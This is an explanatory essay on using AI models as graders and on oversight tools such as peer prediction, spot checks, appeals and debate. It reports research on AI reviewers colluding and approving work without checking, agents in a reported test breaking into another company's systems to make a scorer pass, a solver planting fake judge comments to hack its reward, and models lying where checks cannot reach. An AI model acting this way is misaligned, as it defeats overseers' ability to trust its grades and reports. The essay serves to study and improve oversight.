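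Delphi has since moved from testing to Gensyn's main network, where an outside provider can run the reproducible models for the creator. Gensyn gives no error rate for the test phase but says vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. It now offers templates that remind creators to specify definitions, sources and unusual cases.

GenLayer, another blockchain project, has computers running different models vote on each decision. Anyone can appeal to a larger group, but its members are also computers running models. GenLayer's documentation justifies this design with Condorcet's theorem, which requires the kind of independence that Kota's three models lacked.

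Arbitrators outside crypto have been more cautious. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for construction disputes that two parties argue only in writing. A human arbitrator checks the model's work and certifies every result. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it.

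### Would two models read a contract alike?

Hall considers AI judges more neutral than token holders because the AI has no financial stake in the outcome. Gensyn defines a judge as credibly neutral if its answer depends on the truth and the state of the world but never on who has bet what. Gensyn points out that a coin flip meets this definition. A model that always favored governments' claims over those of their critics would also meet it.

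In one of Hall's examples, people traded more than $6 million on the outcome of a presidential election in Venezuela. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to Maduro, but a "consensus of credible reporting" pointed to the opposition. Two leading models could read the same articles, agree about every event and still give opposite verdicts if one gave more weight to official information and the other to the reporting.

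Kota's results give a rough idea of how often models differ. The three models had identical evidence but were not unanimous on 18% of all questions and 24% of political ones. Today's leading models would probably disagree less often about plain facts. But reading evidence better doesn't settle whether official information or credible reporting should prevail.

The instructions could say which one prevails, and then the models would probably give the same answer. But whoever wrote the instructions would in effect have decided the Venezuelan contract. Many contracts require such a choice. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, UMA considers a market's "spirit and intent" as well as its written criteria. A model instructed to follow the spirit of the Iran contract might base its answer on whether the war was really over, while one instructed to follow the letter might look only for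 the word "permanent" in the agreement.

Someone also has to choose the model, and its maker may have an interest in the answer. For example, any contender's model would be an awkward choice to settle a contract on which company had the best AI model at the end of the year. On Delphi, the market's creator chooses the model. The platform displays the share of markets each creator has settled, and Gensyn's documentation treats a high share as a sign of trustworthiness. But a creator can reach 100% by settling every market on time, even if every verdict is wrong.

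Hall leaves it to people to decide which models to trust and what to do about obvious mistakes. This is reasonable for a betting market, because traders who dislike a judge can refuse to bet. But a developer whose AI system receives a bad grade can't opt out, and neither can members of the public who rely on the grade. An evaluator who uses an AI judge therefore has to justify the choice of model and instructions to people who never agreed to either.

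## What happens when the graders are models that err alike or learn to agree?

Kota's three models failed on many of the same questions, which is why a vote among them barely beat the best of them. The cost of this overlap depends on the correlation between graders' errors. It is 0 if one grader's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, and 1 if they always err together. When n equally accurate graders have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

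n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent graders. At r = 0.3, ten graders count as 2.7, a hundred as 3.26 and a million as 3.33.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging the scores of n independent graders divides the error variance by n. When graders' errors are correlated, the shared errors don't cancel, so the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single grader's. The effective number is the number of independent graders whose average would have the same variance.

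Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose that 100 graders and a textbook are each right 70% of the time. If all the graders copy the textbook on the same 30% of questions and work independently on the rest, the correlation is 0.3 and their majority is right about 91% of the time. If each grader instead copies the textbook on 55% of questions, but different graders choose different questions, the correlation is still 0.3. Whenever the textbook is wrong, however, about 68 of the 100 graders are wrong too, so their majority is right only 70% of the time.

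### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

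Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree a lot just by being right, so the team measured agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, the score is the excess over chance (0.09) divided by the largest possible excess (0.18), or 0.5. The team's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Average similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

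A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, since a judge that gets a question wrong can't credit the right answer.

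More recent work applies the formula to panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair of sentences, and their most common label served as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Hossain and colleagues asked judges which of two responses was better. One panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each, and the other of three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

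| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

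Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone, and Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on. But difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger problem for the figure on leading models. If the key is wrong and three good judges are right, all three are counted as making the same error. Suppose each judge errs independently on 5% of comparisons and the key is wrong on 3%. The judges will then appear to be 92% accurate, which is what Hossain and colleagues measured, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33 when the true correlation is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result for the open models, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the comparisons, so a few bad labels have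 little effect on their results. A measured correlation of 0.56 probably still reflects some real overlap. Bad labels could also explain part of the trend that Kim and Goel found, since they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.9. *SynthAVE* reports a clearer benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel also did beat every individual judge.

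Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The top three models alone reached 93.3%, so independence adds little when it comes from judges that are often wrong.

An overseer also can't assume that a majority vote will be more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. To rely on the best model instead, an overseer would have to know which one it is, which usually means testing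 the models on questions with known answers.

### Inferring who is right from who agrees

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate graders' accuracy without known answers, originally developed for errors in medical records. Suppose graders A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their errors are independent, each is right more often than not, and each is as accurate on "yes" questions as on "no" questions, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

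The Dawid–Skene method finds such solutions by repeated estimation. It usually starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct and estimating each grader's error rates from that. It then calculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to graders that seem reliable, and re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can differ from a majority vote. In the example, when A disagrees with both B and C, A is right 60% of the time.

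Shared errors break the method because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose two independent graders are each right 90% of the time, and an overseer adds three copies of a model that is right 60% of the time. The copies always give the same answer. Three mediocre graders with independent errors would almost never agree on every question, so the method, which assumes independence, estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and that the two good graders are only 58% accurate, the rate at which they agree with the copies. It then accepts the copies' answer every time, with complete confidence, and is wrong on 40% of the questions. Removing two of the copies would raise its accuracy to about 92%.

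Real models aren't exact copies of each other, so the damage is usually smaller. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on one other dataset and about the same on two more. Kohli also weighted the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, but this barely helped.

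Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that, even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges join. A method that uses the true pattern of dependence becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In their example, judges agree strongly on one type of item, sometimes on the wrong label, and split on the other, so the useful clue is how strongly they agree, whichever label they choose. Their method did better than the standard ones on three real datasets. But the pattern of dependence has to be learned from data, and votes alone aren't always enough to identify it. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

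### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The graders' errors discussed so far don't change, but errors can grow when agreement also serves as a training reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and trained it to give that answer more often. They used an answer key only to measure the results.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its score on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, from 46.7% to 83.4%. The model also improved on mathematics problems it hadn't trained on. In some experiments, models became more accurate than their own majority vote had been before training, although that vote had provided the first training labels. One reason is that the labels improve as the model does.

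The results were much weaker on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where scores across six models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 percentage points. A likely explanation is that wrong answers coincide more often on GPQA, which has only four options per question, than on competition problems, whose answers can be almost any number. Suppose a model solves a competition problem 20% of the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over 40 wrong numbers. The right answer will win nearly every vote among 64 attempts, and training will make it more frequent. If the model instead answers a GPQA question correctly 20% of the time but chooses one tempting wrong option 50% of the time, the wrong option will win nearly every vote, and training will make the model more likely to choose it.

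Training on agreement can help or hurt, depending on the model's prior knowledge. It helps when the model already leans toward the right answer but reaches it unreliably, as when it makes careless slips in a calculation, but it reinforces any misconception the model has. Results also vary between models. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

Longer training can undo the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a similar method at first rivaled training on correct answers but can later favor confidently incorrect ones. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, which is a form of the uninformative equilibrium from peer prediction. Here a single model produces all the reports, so separate graders don't need to coordinate.

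Later work describes how this happens on individual questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer earning reward and gaining votes round after round, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the right answer has a majority. A developer without an answer key may not notice a wrong answer gaining the majority, because agreement rises whether the model converges on the right answer or a wrong one.

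Most proposed remedies add evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification* checks answers with a tool before counting them, which works when a program can confirm a calculation. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to the model producing its own reward from a single view of each question. It adds a second view and separates the source of the reward from the model being trained, which makes training more stable. That removes some easy ways to earn the reward, but a misconception that persists in both views would still be rewarded.

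### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, replaces agreement on a single question with consistency across many. The method starts with unlabeled examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. The model estimates the probability of each example's label given all the other examples and their labels. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different final answers to the same problem as correct. Without the penalty, labeling everything "correct" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

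The search changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score, and the model then trains on the result. On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, this worked about as well as training on the true labels. For judging which response was more helpful, it worked better than training on labels from paid workers.

This method depends even more directly on what the model already knows. "True" and "false" are useful categories for predicting text, so a model has probably learned them before anyone asks about them. The researchers also tried an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method couldn't find it because nothing in the unlabeled poems distinguished that preference from any other. The method can also find the wrong category. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues described earlier, such methods often found political leaning more easily than truth.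 On a contested question, the most predictable labels might be those of a school of thought well represented in the training data.

### Reviewers who learn not to check

Agreement can also develop between models that remember their dealings with each other. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two AI agents each complete a task and then review the other's work in each of ten rounds. The rule is to reject work unless the reviewer has read its complete log. But the messages are too short to carry a log, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

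The other agent's work is correct 87% of the time, so after most rejections the reviewer learns that its verdict was wrong. Each correct verdict earns 10 points, so on average accepting without evidence earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. By the fourth round, one agent had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it began to accept. The study that introduced the game covered ten models, and agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of the runs.

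A penalty for accepting bad work is an obvious remedy, but its size has to depend on how good the work is. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting incorrect work costs an extra λ. If work is correct with probability p, accepting without evidence pays more unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

This is about 11 when p is 87% and 196 when p is 99%. Not checking the agents becomes more tempting as they become more reliable.

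PROVE instead rewards reviewers for having evidence. In training, a reviewer who accepts work without reading the log loses a point, whether or not the work is correct, while one who rejects it without reading the log loses nothing. A verdict given after reading the log earns a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. With this training, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. The agents still accepted work when the log was available, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

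The untrained agents had reason to accept, because they had learned that their partner was usually right, and a reviewer judged only on accuracy should accept such a partner's work. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it requires no intent to deceive. It is still a failure of oversight, because a reviewer who accepts everything doesn't help identify the 13% of the work that is wrong. The remedy works because a simple program can check whether the complete log arrived, even if nobody can easily check whether the work is correct. However, the remedy doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the log carefully.

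Agents may also cooperate against the people running them. Luo and colleagues write that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that couldn't be solved.

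*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily models cooperate in this way. It gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as transferring hospital patients, and let two of the agents talk privately. Most of the 19 models it audited showed some tendency to collude without being told to. The audit covered both the agents' messages and their actions, using the group's score to measure how much the actions hurt the shared task. Agents often planned to collude and then acted normally. An overseer who only reads messages could therefore raise false alarms, while one who only looks at results could miss a plan that failed this time. One of the private messages just divides up the work sensibly, so talking privately isn't itself evidence of collusion.

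These experiments didn't reward graders for agreeing. Such a reward would give colluding graders another reason to coordinate. In the test by Qiu and colleagues, deceptive models could outscore honest ones once half the group was deceptive.

### Copying the consensus on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to run AI models, pays graders more when they agree. In each of its markets, participants called miners produce outputs, such as answers or predictions, and validators score them. A program combines the scores into a consensus, giving more weight to validators with more stake. Miners earn more for higher consensus scores, and validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus.

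Scoring outputs takes work, and validators' scores used to be visible on the blockchain, so some validators copied the latest consensus instead of testing anything. This practice, known as weight copying, can pay better than honest work even before counting the effort saved. Suppose ten honest validators score a miner with independent errors of about 5 points. Their average is off by only about 1.6 points, so a validator who submits that average will usually be closer to the next consensus than one who did the tests.

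Copying also weakens the consensus, because validators who copy add no information, however many of them there are. The program caps each score at a level that holders of a majority of the stake support. If copiers hold 60% of the stake, the old scores stay in place whatever the other validators discover.

Bittensor responded by letting markets keep validators' scores encrypted for a time. Validators who copy others' scores then have only old ones to copy, and they lose money if the miners' quality has changed since. If quality changes slowly, the old scores are still close to the current ones, so copying is still profitable.

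An overseer can stop AI graders from literally copying each other by permanently hiding each grader's reports from the others. But a language model, like UMA's voters, may be able to guess what the others will say and report that without checking anything, even if the questions are new each time.

### Scoring agents on their beliefs about each other

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for AI agents whose abilities and goals are unknown to the person instructing them. An agent's type is a full description of what it can do, what it wants and what it believes about the other agents. Each agent reports its type, and the mechanism uses a proper scoring rule to compare the beliefs that go with that type to the other agents' reports.

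Their example has two agents, each of type H or L. Half the time both are H, and otherwise one is H and the other L, with equal chances for each. An agent of type H therefore believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other is H too, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. If an agent's reported type implies a probability b for what the other agent turns out to report, its score is

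2b − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities that type implies).

An H agent who expects the other agent to be honest earns 5/9 on average by reporting H and 3/9 by reporting L. With the same expectation, an L agent earns 1 on average by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Either type earns 2/9 less on average by lying.

As with Miller and colleagues' payments, the designer can multiply the scores until this loss outweighs any gain from lying. If a lie is worth 10 points to the agent, multiplying by 45 is enough. Doing this with people would be expensive, but a reward in training is only a number. A further term cancels the agent's own preferences, and an unlimited penalty deters it from any action except the one the designer wants. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with these tools, honesty and obedience can be an equilibrium for any plan the agents can carry out.

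The proof requires each possible type of agent to hold different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer must know which beliefs go with which type. If H and L agents had the same beliefs about their peers, both reports would earn the same score, and multiplying the scores would still leave them equal.

Copies of one model may fail this condition. Suppose some copies have a hidden goal and others don't, but all learned from the same text that about 90% of AI systems are honest. Their beliefs about each other then don't reveal which copies have the goal. If each copy instead reasons that the others are just like itself, deceptive copies would expect deceptive peers and honest copies would expect honest ones, so their beliefs would differ and the condition would hold. But all the deceptive copies could claim to be honest, and their reports would confirm each other perfectly. The theorem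 shows that honesty is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out such a joint lie, and with larger rewards, any one copy would lose more by telling the truth while the others lied.

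## How much trusted checking is needed, and where should it go?

Someone can usually check a few answers, even when checking all of them is impossible. For example, a specialist can spend a day on one black-hole calculation but can't do that for a thousand. A spot check is a trusted verification of a small, unpredictable share of cases. It can reveal things that no comparison of graders' reports can.

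In the earlier example, graders' checks are 80% accurate on questions where "common" is right 90% of the time. Under several peer prediction rules, these graders earn the same whether they report honestly or all swap the labels. But honest reports match the truth 80% of the time and swapped reports only 20%, so an overseer who checks 11 random questions can tell the two apart about 99% of the time. Graders who judge by response length match the truth half the time, and the overseer needs about 30 checks to tell them from honest graders with 95% reliability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of questions.

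Finding individual mistakes takes more checks, but targeting those checks helps. In Kota's test of three models on Kalshi questions, 100 random checks would find about 17 of the majority vote's errors, while 100 checks limited to questions on which the models disagreed or were less confident would find about 31. The overseer should still check some of the confident, unanimous answers at random, because a mistake that all the graders share looks the same as a correct unanimous answer.

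### The penalty has to make up for rare checks

Spot checks can also deter lying. Suppose a grader gains g from a lie that nobody checks and loses L from a lie that a check exposes. If the overseer checks a random share q of the answers, lying doesn't pay when

qL > (1 − q)g.

With checks on 10% of answers, the penalty for a lie must be more than 9 times the gain to deter lying. At 2% it must be more than 49 times, and at 0.1% more than 999 times. If a lie is worth $1, a grader who faces 2% checks must stand to lose over $49, which few people would risk for a small labeling job.

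The formula assumes that the check is always right. A check that is wrong 5% of the time clears some liars and punishes some honest graders. At a 2% checking rate, the penalty must then exceed about 55 times the gain from lying, or about 123 times if the check is wrong 30% of the time. If the check is right only half the time, no penalty is large enough.

For a person, L can be a deposit, future pay or a job. For an AI system in training, L is lost reward, which a developer can make as large as necessary at no cost. But the system rarely incurs the penalty. When 2% of answers are checked, 13% of batches of 100 answers contain no checked answer, so the system would need many batches to learn from the penalty.

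After training, a penalty has no effect unless developers retrain the model or the model anticipates the consequences of being caught. Developers could promise to withdraw a model after one proven lie. If it lied on 100 answers and each had a 2% chance of being checked, the checks would expose at least one lie 87% of the time. But the threat would deter only a model that acts to avoid being withdrawn, and developers would have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

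A more basic problem is that the checks may not reach the cases that matter. If trusted people can check only easy questions, q is zero for the hard ones. A model that recognizes which questions are too hard to check can lie on them without risk while answering the rest honestly. The overseer therefore has to spend some of the budget on expensive checks of hard questions, even though the same money would buy many more cheap ones.

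### When graders share a shortcut

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that adding peer prediction to spot checks, so that graders are judged partly by their agreement with each other, can make things worse. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar, which takes almost none. In their model, every student who glances at an essay gets the same impression, and that impression is unrelated to the essay's quality.

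They prove that if a payment rule uses only the graders' reports and its designer doesn't know the statistics of what graders observe, there are always situations in which all the graders earn more by reporting what they saw at a glance. This is because, for any two kinds of observation the rule can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other, and the designer can't tell from the reports whether that one is the careful judgement or the glance.

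They then compare two schemes in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, checks a random share of the essays. The combined scheme uses peer prediction to set the pay for unchecked essays, while the plain scheme pays a fixed amount for them.

In the running example, paying graders to match the trusted answer wouldn't work, because a grader who always says "common" matches it 90% of the time and an honest grader only 80%. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which a grader's reports match the trusted answers to other questions. Suppose the organizer multiplies both this score and the cross-question peer score described earlier by $100, and each careful look costs the grader $1 of effort.

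| | Average pay for a checked question | Average pay for an unchecked question under peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | $10.80 | $6.48 |
| All go by length | $0 | $50.00 |

Under the plain scheme, the organizer needs to check just over 9% of the questions to make looking carefully worth the effort, whatever the other graders do. Under the combined scheme, the organizer needs to check about 82% to make honest graders better off than graders who all go by length. Smaller peer payments bring that figure down toward 9%, but never below it. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that it covers every peer prediction mechanism they knew of that doesn't require advance knowledge of the statistics. They also report that a plain scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

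The comparison requires the combined scheme to make honesty pay better than the shortcut, which is a demanding standard. If the organizer only wants honesty to be stable, the combined scheme in the example needs no checks, because among honest peers an honest grader earns $5.48 after the cost of looking and one who goes by length earns nothing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether graders would settle on honesty when a shortcut pays better, and in the Halloween experiment described earlier they mostly didn't.

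In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to three of the assumptions. The first is that graders are paid separately for each question. A tournament that ranks graders and pays the best ones often motivates them more cheaply. The second is that the payments for checked questions are fixed. If the organizer can raise them freely, the plain scheme needs almost no checks, and if they are tiny it needs many, so the required share of checked questions means little unless the payment size is also known. The third is that graders who make no effort all see exactly the same thing. Peer prediction is worthless under that assumption, so unsurprisingly, adding it doesn't help.

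Xu and colleagues propose measuring a peer prediction rule by the share of questions that a plain checking scheme would have to check to motivate graders equally well. In a simulation with 50 graders and 500 questions, several rules motivated graders as well as checking about half of the questions would. But lazy graders in the simulation answered at random, so they had no shortcut to agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a serious problem in practice. They give the example of people labeling chatbot answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

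Later mechanisms are designed to use the shortcut to reward careful grading. One by Kong and Schoenebeck assumes that a careful grader also knows what a careless one would notice, and pays careful graders for predicting the careless reports. That could work when the shortcut is length, which any reader can see. It would not help with a mistake that careful graders also make.

Another approach is to change where the checks go. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Trusted evaluators check only the top layer, and students in each lower layer are rewarded based on comparison with the students above them. The checks give the top students reason to be honest, which gives the next layer reason to be honest, and so on down. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentives at the top are strong enough. With AI graders, this would mean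 concentrating trusted checks on a few models and using those models to grade the rest, but any mistake the checks missed at the top would pass down to every layer.

### A trusted reviewer who hears appeals

Trusted checks can also follow complaints instead of a random sample. The layered settlement design by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, keeps UMA's proposals and votes but adds a trusted reviewer above the voters. Once someone challenges a proposed answer, it works as follows:

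1. The system estimates how much an attacker could gain from a false verdict and announces a reward for voters.
2. Voters commit stake to the question, and the vote goes ahead only if the stake is large enough.
3. The vote settles the question, and winning bets pay out immediately, but the voters' stake stays locked for a while (48 hours in the simulation).
4. During that time, anyone who posts a bond can appeal to the reviewer, who can confiscate the stake behind a wrong vote and use it to compensate the people who lost money.

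The main theorem is that no group of voters can profit from a false verdict on any question the system accepts. This requires the system to meet the condition for economic security given earlier and to limit how often voters can reuse the same stake. For example, a voter with $1,000 could be the sole backer of one question that needs $600 of stake, but not of two, because the same dollars can't pay two penalties.

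In the simulation described earlier, 99% of the accepted markets needed a reward of at most about $120. Liu and colleagues had no data on how much effort checking took, so they assumed an average cost of $1 per voter, for about five minutes of human work. With AI-assisted checking at $0.20 per voter, the maximum reward for those markets falls to about $20.

These amounts are small because the checks are short. The required reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking, so a question that costs each voter $800 in specialist work to check could require a reward of up to $96,000 at the same percentile. The model also assumes that every voter who takes part checks and learns the right answer, so it doesn't account for voters who skip the work and guess.

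The guarantee also assumes that someone appeals every manipulated verdict and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer is biased, honest voters lose their stake, and everyone has a reason to vote for the answer they expect the reviewer to give. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions, such as those about Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's bitcoin sale, because a reviewer can't fairly punish a wrong vote when there is no single right answer.

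Appeals make good use of a reviewer's time because undisputed cases need no review. But an appeal requires someone who notices the mistake and has enough at stake to post a bond. A trader who lost $10,000 to a false verdict has a strong reason to appeal, but a wrong grade for an AI system might harm thousands of users slightly, possibly without any of them noticing. Random checks would still be needed to catch mistakes nobody appeals. The reviewer's decision also comes after the verdict takes effect and doesn't reverse it. In AI training, an overseer would have to correct the grade and undo what the model had learned from it.

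### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions need no reviewer because later events settle them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests AI agents on prediction market questions for this reason. The paper notes that the outcome doesn't depend on any judge's opinion and that a model can't have memorized an outcome that came after its training data ends.

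Besides the delay, this approach is limited by unclear wording and by the many questions that never have a public outcome. Ordinary prediction markets require an event that outsiders can observe and verify, and *Evidence Markets* (2026) gives language model evaluation as an important example of a question that is hard for them. Kalshi tried a simple version with a contract on whether a certain Claude model would be "top-ranked" on April 30, 2026. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes this contract from its data because the rules never specified which ranking counted. The result therefore depended on which ranking Kalshi chose.

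Experiments produce outcomes deliberately. For example, a chemist who doubts an AI's prediction about a reaction can run the reaction. But some experiments are too slow, expensive or dangerous to run, and no experiment can show whether a contract was fair. Formal proof, discussed in the first section, can settle more questions than experiments can in mathematics, but very few in other fields.

### Markets that settle themselves

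Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to keep the benefits of a prediction market when no outcome will ever arrive. Traders state a probability one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final report then takes the place of the outcome, and each trader earns

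r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

where p is the previous trader's probability, q is the trader's own and r is the final one. If a trader moves the probability from 50% to 70% and the market ends at 80%, the trader earns 0.17. If it ends at 40%, the trader loses 0.17. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for the formula to reward honesty.

The final trader has seen everyone else's reports and so knows more than any earlier trader. If enough independent information arrives after a trader's report, a lie in that report will barely affect the final probability, so the trader does best to be honest. The random ending matters because the last trader has great power over everyone's pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that it keeps traders from knowing they are last until it is too late to profit from it.

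Honesty is an equilibrium if the traders share a prior and their information is independent given the truth. If everyone repeats the same probability, nobody earns anything, which removes one incentive to collude. But swapping "yes" and "no" is still an equilibrium, and any mistaken belief that all the traders share would carry into the final price. *Carroll Mechanisms* also raises the worry that, if traders have different priors, each camp might dismiss the other as foolish and keep pushing the price back toward its own view, so the payoff would depend on which camp traded last.

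Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on self-resolving markets, and Lehmann is skeptical that these markets will work. Lehmann describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their pay.

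Trusted checks would fit naturally at the end of such a market. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an organizer who has a few trusted people can have them make the final reports. Earlier traders then have a reason to predict what careful, honest people will conclude. The trusted people don't need to know the answer at the start, since they can learn from the other traders, but they must be able to recognize good evidence.

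### Debate

Debate gives a weak judge less to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or weaker model decides which is right. Suppose the two systems disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. The judge can ask both for the value after step 500. If the values match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. After ten questions that each halve the range in this way, only one step is left to check.

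Many disputes don't divide so neatly. A long argument can contain a mistake that neither side can locate, and a dispute about values may have no step that settles it. The judge can also be fooled, so the practical question is whether debate helps the kinds of judges that exist.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in training. A model solved mathematics problems, a copy of it criticized the solutions, and a weaker, unchanging model judged them. The solver received more reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received more when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

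Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written as if they came from the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

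In early tests without a word limit, however, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They tested only mathematics, where a confident falsehood is easier to expose than it would be in most contested questions.

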